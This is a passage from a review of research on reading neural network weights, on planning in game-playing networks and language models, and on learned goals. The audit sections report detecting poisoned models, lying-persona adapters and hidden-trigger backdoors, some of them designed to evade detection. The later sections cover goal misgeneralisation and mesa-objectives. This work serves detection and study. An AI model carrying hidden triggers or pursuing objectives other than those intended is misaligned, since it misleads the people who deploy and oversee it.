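- In the last, the agent is confined to the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire shots instead of moving it.

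Astra recovered the layout in every run. It also found the exact six holes that an earlier, less trained Whac-A-Mole network had used. But it incorrectly described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them, and it never identified that the spaceship fires the bullets. In one of three runs on the last game, it inferred that an agent that never leaves its row but has strong weights for "up" and "down" must use those actions for something else, and suggested shooting. Goworek and colleagues found no other case in which it worked out how a game works.

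A single correct answer can make this ability look more reliable than it is. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) described a much smaller model succeeding on an example from the MIT post. Goworek and colleagues found that, in 132 attempts at the four games, this model named the right game 38% of the time, compared with 15% when they shuffled the weights. The model gets some information from the weights, but not reliably.

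Kundu removed the spatial map by using networks that play Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, where neighbouring inputs have no spatial relation. Claude Opus 5.5 identified Pong and Freeway in all five attempts at each and Breakout in four of five, but never Ms. Pac-Man. For Pong and Breakout, it found the bytes with unusually large weights, then used its knowledge of published memory maps of the games to work out what those bytes meant. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but recalled no map that fitted them.

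In another of Kundu's tests, networks for simple control tasks had extra inputs that were always zero. Claude named the right task in all seven answers that mentioned unused inputs and in none of the other 21. In one case, it explicitly read the weights as a record of training. It argued that an unused input gets no gradient, so its weights should still have the pattern set at initialization. It counted six inputs whose weights had changed and correctly named a task with six inputs.

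### Moving the labels

A language model that correctly says a network classifies ships and frogs may have worked this out from the weights or guessed it from a familiar format. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers, each with about 125,000 parameters, as plain text. Claude had no tools and was not given the names of the datasets or classes.

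One classifier had learned CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. The final layer computes

z = Wh + b

where h holds the last hidden activations and z has one score for each class. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Reordering the rows of W and the entries of b in the same way does this without changing anything else. The network gives each photograph the same scores as before, in different positions, and its accuracy is unchanged.

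Reordering the classes helps show how a model reached its answer. A model that ignored the weights and recited the standard order would still put the vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. A model that traced visual features through the network would find them at their new positions, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and could identify them as vehicles. Claude used the weights to group those four outputs together, but named them from memory, using the standard order. It mistook the automobile and truck outputs for deer and horse, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted.

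Shuffling the weights could not have shown this, because it destroys the grouping along with everything else. Claude made similar errors on other datasets. A network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy had a hidden feature that responded to green and favoured output 4. Claude correctly described the link between green and output 4 but called the output "frog", when it stood for trees.

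Claude was better at inferring how training had gone. It used a stored running average to work out that one network had taken about three training steps. The average starts at 1 and keeps nine-tenths of its value at each step. If the values being averaged in are close to zero, it should be about 0.9³ = 0.729 after three steps, which matches the file.

Ahmed ran the label test only once, on Claude rather than Astra. The prompt also invited Claude to answer with the name of a well-known dataset, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. The result therefore doesn't show how well a model with tools could do.

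### The same repair in different weights

The MIT post reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B improved from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), the starting score was low because the model kept repeating its reasoning until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, which happened in 93% of its answers. Astra traced the repetition to one direction that the MLP blocks in layers 15 and 19 write into the activations, and subtracted it from 64 columns of output weights in each block. This changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1%. The successful session lasted about 20 hours, according to the Russian business site Инк.

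The edit removed a fault but gave the model no new mathematical knowledge. The same approach did not significantly improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely repeats itself, because its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause. Goworek and colleagues also cite an analysis in which Curtis Pyke found that the gain for Qwen shrinks sharply under other settings for choosing tokens.

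Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same model and between 10 and 50 batches of runs. Claude raised the score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1% by changing how the model turns its final activations into words. It scaled down the scores of all tokens and adjusted the scores of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. It did not change the direction that Astra had removed.

Scaling down the scores makes the choice of tokens more random. If one token's score is 4 higher than another's, the model is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to choose it. Halving all the scores reduces this to about 7 times. A model stuck in a loop then has more chances to leave it. This scaling alone raised the MATH-500 score to about 21%, and it accounted for nearly all the improvement on a separate test of following instructions.

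Astra's success doesn't prove that the fault was in the layers it changed, since Claude's edit at the output worked at least as well. The edits to facts that Hase and colleagues studied have the same limitation. Showing that layers 15 and 19 cause the loops would require evidence about the unedited model, such as whether the direction becomes active when a loop begins.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested such abilities under stricter control. Its software records every permitted run of a network and flags code that chains together the steps of a forward pass without permission. Scores range from 0 to 1, and flagged runs count as 0 until someone reviews them.

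| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Writing networks | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Repairing networks | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Compressing networks without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

No agent repaired language models nearly as well as gradient descent can. The agents also couldn't tell an edit that is merely difficult from one that needs knowledge the network never acquired. On those tasks, Claude did no better than random guessing.

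### Audits from weights alone

The MIT post suggested that a model could look for hidden problems in another model without running it, but didn't test this. Goworek and colleagues tested the idea on language models with 190 million parameters. They trained one normally and poisoned another so that it writes gibberish whenever its input contains a certain keyword. Astra had to say which model was poisoned. It could open both files as text but could not run any code.

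| What Astra had to pick out | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter for a lying or scamming persona, against a harmless persona | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger, against a harmless one | 13 of 32, or 17 of 32 with more reasoning |

The first result is clearly better than chance. The second, seven correct answers out of ten, is weak evidence because guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. The score of 23 out of 32 would be unlikely by chance if the trials were independent, but they reused the same four adapters. For adapters with a hidden trigger, Astra did no better than guessing.

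In all ten successes on the first task, Astra relied on some special tokens that rarely appear in ordinary text. Their vectors had been trained in the poisoned model, but in the clean model they still looked as they had at the start of training. Astra mistook these tokens for the trigger. The gibberish contained tokens from the whole vocabulary, so training on it had probably changed their vectors. The changes were a record of unusual training data, much like the near-zero rows left by absent tokens.

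Astra never identified a trigger or described what an altered model would do. For the model poisoned at the end of training, it mostly claimed that the model had learned to stop early. The size of the files may be part of the difficulty. Kundu measured 2.6 to 4.6 tokens per printed weight, so each file would contain at least several hundred million tokens, and Astra can have looked at only a small part of it. An auditor could still use such a check to decide which of two models to examine first, as long as a clean model is available for comparison.

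### Training a model to read weights

Astra and Claude are general-purpose models, but Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters specifically to read weights. Their target networks were one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters. The language model receives each row of a weight matrix as a vector of the kind it uses for tokens, rather than as printed numbers. A learned linear map produces this vector, and a tag identifies the matrix the row came from.

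First they asked the reader to predict a target network's output, which requires using the weights as a program. When the reader had to compute a whole MLP block in one forward pass, its accuracy stuck at 45%. The block's output is

h + W₂g(W₁h)

where h is the input and g is a nonlinear function. Because h is part of the output, a classifier that looks only at h and ignores both matrices already gets 45.1%. The reader had learned this shortcut.

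Kabra and colleagues then split the computation between the reader and ordinary code. For each forward pass of the target network, the reader makes five passes, each doing one multiplication by a weight matrix. The code applies the nonlinear functions, rescales the activations and sends each result to the next step. With this setup, accuracy on new target networks reached 99.0%. The reader had learned to multiply by weights it had never seen, but it did not carry out the whole program by itself.

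A second version answers questions about a network, such as whether it has dead units. Its training data included networks with harmless defects but none with a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger. The researchers combined its answers into a suspicion score and measured how often a randomly chosen network with a backdoor scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one. This happened 93% of the time for a standard backdoor and 81% of the time for a mix of four kinds, including some designed to escape detection. At a threshold that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the score also flagged a fifth of the clean networks.

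Starting this version from the reader that had learned to simulate networks lowered the figure for the mix from 81% to 73%. On the whole, being able to execute weights didn't help the reader recognise unusual ones. The detector relied on statistical signs of a backdoor, and Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't identify the mechanism.

Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method that Goel and colleagues published in 2025, trains a model to describe in ordinary language how fine-tuning has changed it, according to Kabra and colleagues. The altered model generates the description itself, so the weight difference is part of the computation instead of being given to another model as numbers. The method needs a base model to define the difference, whereas a weight oracle works on a single set of weights.

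### Weights as a format for programs

Some engineers now treat weights as compiled programs. Program-as-Weights, a Python library, is for functions that are hard to write as ordinary code but easy to describe or illustrate, such as picking out urgent messages. A trained compiler turns the description into a small set of weights. These weights specialise a fixed model, which acts as the interpreter and runs the function on each new input. The user can keep the weights as a small file and reuse them.

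Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, have a language model write ordinary code that edits a network. The code p takes the network's weights W and some information I about a new task, and returns new weights:

W′ = p(W, I)

In one test, a small transformer had learned to follow commands built from words such as "walk", "look" and "run". Its training data included "jump" only by itself, and it got every longer command with "jump" wrong. A language model wrote code that moved the vector for "jump" to the average of the vectors for the other three words and added output weights for the jumping action. These changes to 257 weights raised accuracy on the longer commands from 0% to 99.8%, because the network could already combine the other verbs. The language model did not rely on reading the weights alone, since it could also run the network and test several candidates.

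Li and colleagues then took ten edits that made image classifiers more robust and tried to transfer them to five separately trained networks. Copying the weight changes had almost no effect. Rerunning the same code on each new network, so that it could find the relevant units there, produced 83% to 110% of the original gain on average. A procedure for finding useful weight changes can therefore work across networks that share no starting point, even when the changes themselves don't transfer.

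### How far the contrast goes

Language models can read a network back as a program if its weights were written rather than trained, because the writer decided what each unit would do, used few weights and made many of them act as switches. When the same models read a trained network without tools, they mainly recover a record of which inputs were active and how far training moved the weights, then supply the meaning from prior knowledge. They recover much less of the program, such as the rule for which action hits a mole.

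However, the tests differed in the tools available as well as in the kind of network. The models that decompiled the written Breakout network could use Python, while Astra had only text when it read the trained game networks. A fairer test would give the decompilers the same tools and a trained Breakout network of the same size.

Models using Python have recovered more than a record of inputs from trained weights. In Kundu's experiments, Claude multiplied together the weight matrices of small language models and, in all 15 runs, identified the attention head that copies earlier text. But it classified all three models as trained on English, when one was trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Roman letters. Claude also identified the sycophantic version of Gemma 3 270M from weights alone in all six runs, where Astra had failed, though Kundu had supplied the vocabulary and the table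 of token vectors.

Astra's success on the game networks, which have about 17,000 weights, doesn't show that it could trace an arbitrary network of that size, because the game networks have very informative inputs. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks with 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. Failure to read a trained network also doesn't show that it contains no program. Nanda and colleagues found one in the network for modular addition, but they did much more than read its weights to find it.

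## Plans: computed at run time by fixed weights

A network that plays a game well may react only to the current board, or it may work out several moves ahead and choose its next move based on where they lead. In this section, a plan is an internal state that represents future steps and affects the present choice.

Someone who says that a trained network plans could mean three things. The weights may contain a plan, such as a fixed series of moves for a certain position. They may contain a procedure for making plans, in which case each plan appears only when the network runs. Or the network may merely behave as if it planned. Similarly, a taxi driver may have memorised the route to the airport, may work it out from knowledge of the streets, or may just turn towards the low-flying planes at every junction, and a passenger might not notice the difference.

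Researchers can't tell which of these is happening from behaviour alone. They have to find the state that represents future steps, change it, and see whether the present choice changes too. To find out what the weights contribute, they also have to trace how that state arises.

### Future moves in a box-pushing game

The fullest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. A type of recurrent network called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) plays Sokoban well. It carries activations from one move to the next and runs its three layers three times before each move. It learns from rewards, without being given a model of the game's rules.

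A DRC solves more levels if researchers make it wait before its first move, which looks like planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this could have other causes, so they looked for the plan itself. In their view, a planning network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

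The researchers trained linear probes on the 32 activations that a layer keeps for each square. One probe predicted whether a box would later leave the square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would later arrive at the square, and from which direction. The researchers could label the squares only after each level ended, because the labels depended on what the network did in the rest of the game. The probes did far better than similar probes trained on the board instead of the activations. Their predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps, the predicted routes became more accurate as it kept computing.

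To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and added its vector for a direction at the start of the long route. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% when they added random vectors of similar size. When the routes were for a box, the box took the long one in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% with random vectors.

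The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. This would be hard to explain if the decoded arrows merely reflected a choice the network had made elsewhere. The weights were the same with and without the added vectors, so the difference between the two plans was in the activations.

### One extension, step by step

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the weights produce such routes in another DRC. They could read the plan without probes because many of the 96 channels in the network's state stand for a direction. Each channel has one activation per square. High activation in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the network will push a box right from that square.

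They classified 59 channels as path channels, which hold the future movements of boxes or the player. Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't explain the gap, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

The weights that connect the channels are convolution kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square. Consider six squares in a row, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6. Kernels that read the board switch on the box-right channel at square 2, where the box is, and at square 5, from which a push would put the box on the target. In simplified form, the next step of the computation is

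new a_s = a_{s−1} + a_s + a_{s+1} − b_s

where a_s is the channel's activation at square s. The stop signal b_s is 1 at square 1, behind the box, and at square 6, the target. Elsewhere it is 0.

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum over the square and its neighbours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation after the stop signal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

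The term a_{s−1} extends the route forwards from the box. Pushing the box right from square 2 moves it to square 3, where the network can push it right again. The term a_{s+1} extends the route backwards from the target. After one step the two ends meet, and the active squares 2, 3, 4 and 5 form a complete plan of four pushes.

In this example the weights are the coefficients of 1 in front of the three activations. They would be the same for a box in any other row or level. The plan is the last row of the table, which consists of activations. As the network carries out the plan, each new view of the board cancels the step just taken. The weights thus hold a fact about the game, that pushing a box right moves it one square right, as a procedure that applies this fact.

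The real network has several channels for each direction, some of them for moves more than about ten steps away, and nonlinear functions that keep the activations within limits. Some kernels pass activation from one direction's channels to another's, which lets a route turn corners. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so routes continue straight when they can. Other weights make the directions suppress each other at the same square, so only the stronger route stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

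The same kernels also let the network abandon a bad route. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along the route until an alternative replaces it. In one level, the researchers made the activations at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through it.

The researchers also changed the procedure itself, by multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the network's state by 1.2. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its routes faded before the two ends met. It had failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15, but after the change it solved them up to 25 by 25. A uniform change to the weights would be unlikely to have this effect if the weights stored a separate solution for each level. Larger multiples were less reliable, and in one case the activations became chaotic.

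In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues kept the weights fixed and started the network with two unfinished routes already in its activations. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each was two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. It apparently prefers whichever route connects first, which in ordinary play is usually the shorter one. (What a plan is for, and whether the network has a goal, are separate questions.)

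Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. They found similar channels and kernels in four more DRCs trained from different random starts. But the DRC design favours this solution, because it keeps separate activations for each square and its kernels connect neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with a different architecture.

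### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests for planning in a more complex game. It studies the neural network from Leela Chess Zero without the separate program that normally searches through possible moves. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that chooses a move in one forward pass and keeps a vector for each of the 64 squares.

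Many positions don't require looking ahead, so the researchers began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead to the rook's move before choosing the knight's, its activations for h4 should affect that choice.

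Jenner and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations for one square with those from a run on a slightly altered board. They picked alterations that changed Leela's move but had little effect on the weaker network, to exclude simple rules that both networks had learned. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also replaced the activations for each of the 61 squares that played no special part in the puzzle, and the largest reduction among these was only 0.55 on average.

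They also identified some of the weights involved. One attention head often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Cutting this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting all the head's other connections together. Other heads each follow the moves of one type of piece. In puzzles like the example, blocking the rook heads from carrying information out of h4 keeps the network from computing what a rook there would attack. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

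These results come from positions chosen because they seemed to require looking ahead. They were weaker when the first two moves ended on different squares, which happened in only 17% of the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concludes that learned priors can override the result of looking ahead when the network chooses a move.

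### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could finish a couplet by looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, chooses earlier. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, describes their main experiment. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before it had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. (These features came from a large transcoder.)

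The researchers suppressed the two features and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the predicted last word only when they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The interventions also changed the earlier words of the line to suit the new ending.

The experiment that varied the position of the change used only one poem, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Because the model and the transcoder are private, outsiders have had to test the idea on other models.

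Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write both that word and something beforehand that prepares for it. Their first test used the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", after which a model should write "an" only if it is going to write "accountant". Of the Qwen-3 models they examined closely, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this consistently. Suppressing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening such features helped smaller models that had got the article wrong.

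A feature for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by holding the model's other features fixed, which made the effect much weaker. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit. But they found similar features when a model had to choose between "there is" and "there are" before the answer to a subtraction, where a stock phrase is less likely. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom prepared for it far ahead.

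Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether a model uses the information it holds at the line break of a couplet. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a probe could predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, though with only five pairs of prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect at any layer, and those models kept using the last word of the first line.

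In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information to the line break. Transferring only what these heads had read from the first line's last word produced the other rhyme 57% of the time. This identifies some of the weights that pass the rhyme on, but doesn't establish that the model has chosen a word, because Ma and Rui counted any word with the right rhyme. The line break may hold only the sound the next line has to match. Lindsey and colleagues have better evidence of a plan, because they could install a particular word and the rest of the line adjusted to it.

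Jacopin tested four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and could not find a plan at the line break. In one version of the test on Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature for a word such as "around" at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme didn't change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." Jacopin chose features that raise a word's score, so they may have been the wrong kind to reveal a plan.

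Jacopin therefore ran a test that did not use features. He took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied all the activations at the line break from one to the other. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be chance. Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed well enough for this test. He describes the plan as "not recovered" and leaves open whether larger models have one.

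By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It counts a representation of the rhyme family at the end of the first line as part of planning if later words help the model reach that rhyme. According to Ma and Rui, most of the models rely on the first line's last word. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether representing the required rhyme counts as planning how the line will end.

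### Planning or a familiar pattern?

A learned response to familiar patterns could leave many of the same traces as planning. A chess network trained on thousands of knight sacrifices may recognise an arrangement of pieces and respond with the right first move. If h4 is part of the arrangement, changing the activations at h4 would disrupt the recognition. A probe could also decode the rook's move, because that move usually follows. In a couplet, "carrot" and "grab it" might prompt "rabbit" by association alone. Hanna and Ameisen give the extreme case of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, though writing the series requires no planning.

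The most informative intervention replaces a future step with a different one without changing the present situation. A network that only recognises patterns would not be expected to find new steps that lead to the new end. The Sokoban network found such steps when it completed the long route, as did Claude 3.5 Haiku when it wrote a line that led up to "green". In chess, Jenner and colleagues disrupted the information about the third move but did not substitute a different third move to see whether the first move changed to suit it. Their comparison with a weaker network also can't rule out patterns that only the stronger network had learned. The chess results are therefore clearer evidence that the network uses information about future moves than that it works those moves out step by step.

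When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the negative signal at the wall, the route changed as their account of the procedure implies it should. The rook heads provide similar evidence in chess, although a detector for a familiar checkmate might use the same heads.

Where an intervention works also matters. Jacopin found that random features had their greatest effect right before the model produced a token. A feature that makes the model produce a word only when applied at that point is weak evidence of planning, since it may simply raise the word's score. An effect that begins at the line break and lasts until the rhyme is harder to explain that way.

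Bush and colleagues also found that their network still formed plans in unfamiliar situations, such as levels with extra boxes, with no player, or with walls that appeared during play. Comparable tests are difficult for language models. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) suggests that models have special features for rhyme because rhymed verse is common in their training text. It found no comparable features for types in computer code or for cooking, so it could not apply its test there. Success with couplets may therefore be weak evidence about planning in other kinds of writing.

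Planning can, however, be built from pattern responses. A kernel that extends a Sokoban route by one square is a learned response to a small, familiar pattern. The network plans by applying such responses repeatedly and combining their results into routes that never occurred in training.

### What a stored plan would look like

A network can store a sequence without storing a plan. The matrix M generates "to err is human" by computing each word from the one before. When it generates "err", none of its activations represents "human", and changing the weight that leads from "is" to "human" would not affect the choice of "err".

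A plan would count as stored only if the weights held a particular series of steps for a particular situation and the network retrieved the later steps in time for them to affect the first. For example, a network trained on a single Sokoban level might retrieve the whole solution as soon as the level appeared, without building it square by square. If the first push depended on the fifth, editing the weights that store the fifth push should also change the first, but leave plans for other levels the same.

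None of the studies described here found a stored plan, but none looked for one, and their tasks made one unlikely. Taufeeque and colleagues' network was trained on 900,000 levels and also solves new ones, whose complete solutions it can't have memorised. A stored plan is more likely in a language model that can recite long texts. The model might, for example, have memorised a strategy guide whose early steps make sense only because of the later ones. To test whether the model uses the guide as a plan, researchers could edit a late step in the weights and check whether the model starts preparing for the new step.

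## Goals: a stored objective or a trained tendency

The Sokoban network seems to have the goal of putting boxes on targets, because its plans end that way. It might compute how good an outcome is and choose moves that improve it, or it might have learned responses that happen to lead there. These two mechanisms would look the same in familiar levels but could lead to different behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

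### Three objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish three senses of a system's objective. The base objective is the criterion that training uses to select weights, such as total reward. The mesa-objective is a criterion that the trained network itself uses to select outputs or plans. The behavioural objective is what the system appears to be optimising, judging by its behaviour.

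Not every network has a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the search for a design that would do this was carried out by its designer, not by the cap. The cap still has a behavioural objective, though it may be the trivial one of doing whatever the cap does.

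Suppose an agent walks along a row of 12 squares. In training it always starts on the left, and a coin always lies on square 10. Three networks would all collect the coin every time:

- Network R always steps right.
- Network T scores the squares on either side by how close they are to square 10 and steps to the better one.
- Network C does the same, but works out the coin's position from the image and scores squares by how close they are to the coin.

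If the coin is on square 4 and the agent is on square 6, C goes left while R and T go right. If the agent starts on square 12 and the coin is back on square 10, C and T go left while R walks into the end of the row.

The base objective is part of the training code, and reward only scales the updates, so this objective doesn't require the weights to have any particular structure. The behavioural objective doesn't either, since very different weights can produce the same behaviour. A mesa-objective does, because the weights must specify how to generate options, how to score them and how to use the scores to choose one. In T, the target is a 10 stored in the weights, and changing it to 7 sends the agent to square 7 from anywhere. In C, the target's position is an activation, and the weights store the rule that being close to the coin is good.

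A simpler network could move right when it is below square 10 and left when it is above it. It would make the same moves as T and also contain an adjustable 10, but like a thermostat it would not compare options. Hubinger and colleagues would not call it an optimiser, although they acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. The term "represented objective" is broader, covering any internal variable that specifies an outcome and that the network uses to choose among actions, whether or not the network searches.

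### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a real case of this ambiguity in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. The agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The paper uses the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases like this, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different objective from the one that training rewarded.

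The share of coins collected can hide the problem, because the coin often lies on the agent's way. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent walked through it in all 114 cases. Yet the network's critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The critic's estimates guide training, but the agent's moves come from a separate output, so someone who searched the network for a goal and found the critic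 might wrongly conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

The wall test rules out one candidate goal but doesn't show that the agent represents another. The network might compare how far right each option leads, or it might have learned to press "right" and to jump when something is in the way. Either would take the agent through the wall. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

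Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at collecting it in new positions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. "Collects coins" describes such an agent better than it described the original, but the agent's behaviour still doesn't reveal how the network collects them.

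### The cheese in the maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the internals of another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters trained to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

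About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. The researchers found 11 channels whose activations marked the position of the cheese. They replaced these activations with ones from other mazes and checked the network's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the preferred move changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%, so the channels affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's position.

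They could also often steer the mouse towards a chosen part of the maze, even past the real cheese, by setting the corresponding one of the 32,768 activations at this point to a large positive number. They measured this by removing the cheese and taking a kind of average of the probabilities of the correct moves along the path to each target square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

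Editing these channels changes where the network locates the cheese, but the network still pursues it. In terms of direction of fit, the channels describe the maze. Another of Mini and colleagues' experiments supports this reading. They took the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, often just as if the network couldn't see it. Adding it had no effect on how often the mouse went for the cheese, which would be odd if the difference measured the strength of a desire.

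So if the network has a goal of reaching cheese, that goal must involve the weights that turn the cheese's position into moves. Mini and colleagues didn't rewrite those weights to make the mouse seek something else. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, where many channels act as signals to "go up" or "go right". When the cheese was outside its usual region, these channels often indicated the path to the top right instead of the path to the cheese. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studied a related agent with several targets and found no channels specialised for choosing between them. Strongly negative activations marked regions of interest on the map, and they became less negative as the agent collected the objects there.

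The swaps between mazes are better evidence than the hand edits because they used values from the network's own runs, whereas Mini and colleagues tuned the size of the hand edit to get a strong effect. As with parasite features, a successful intervention may show only what a direction can make a network do. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), replacing the network's whole state at the point of intervention with the state from another run shows what the network itself does. Mini and colleagues swapped only 11 channels.

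*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found similar information in a language model navigating a grid. Probes recovered a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. This result again shows that the network has information about where to go, but it leaves open whether anything in the network specifies that it should go there.

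### A model with a hidden objective

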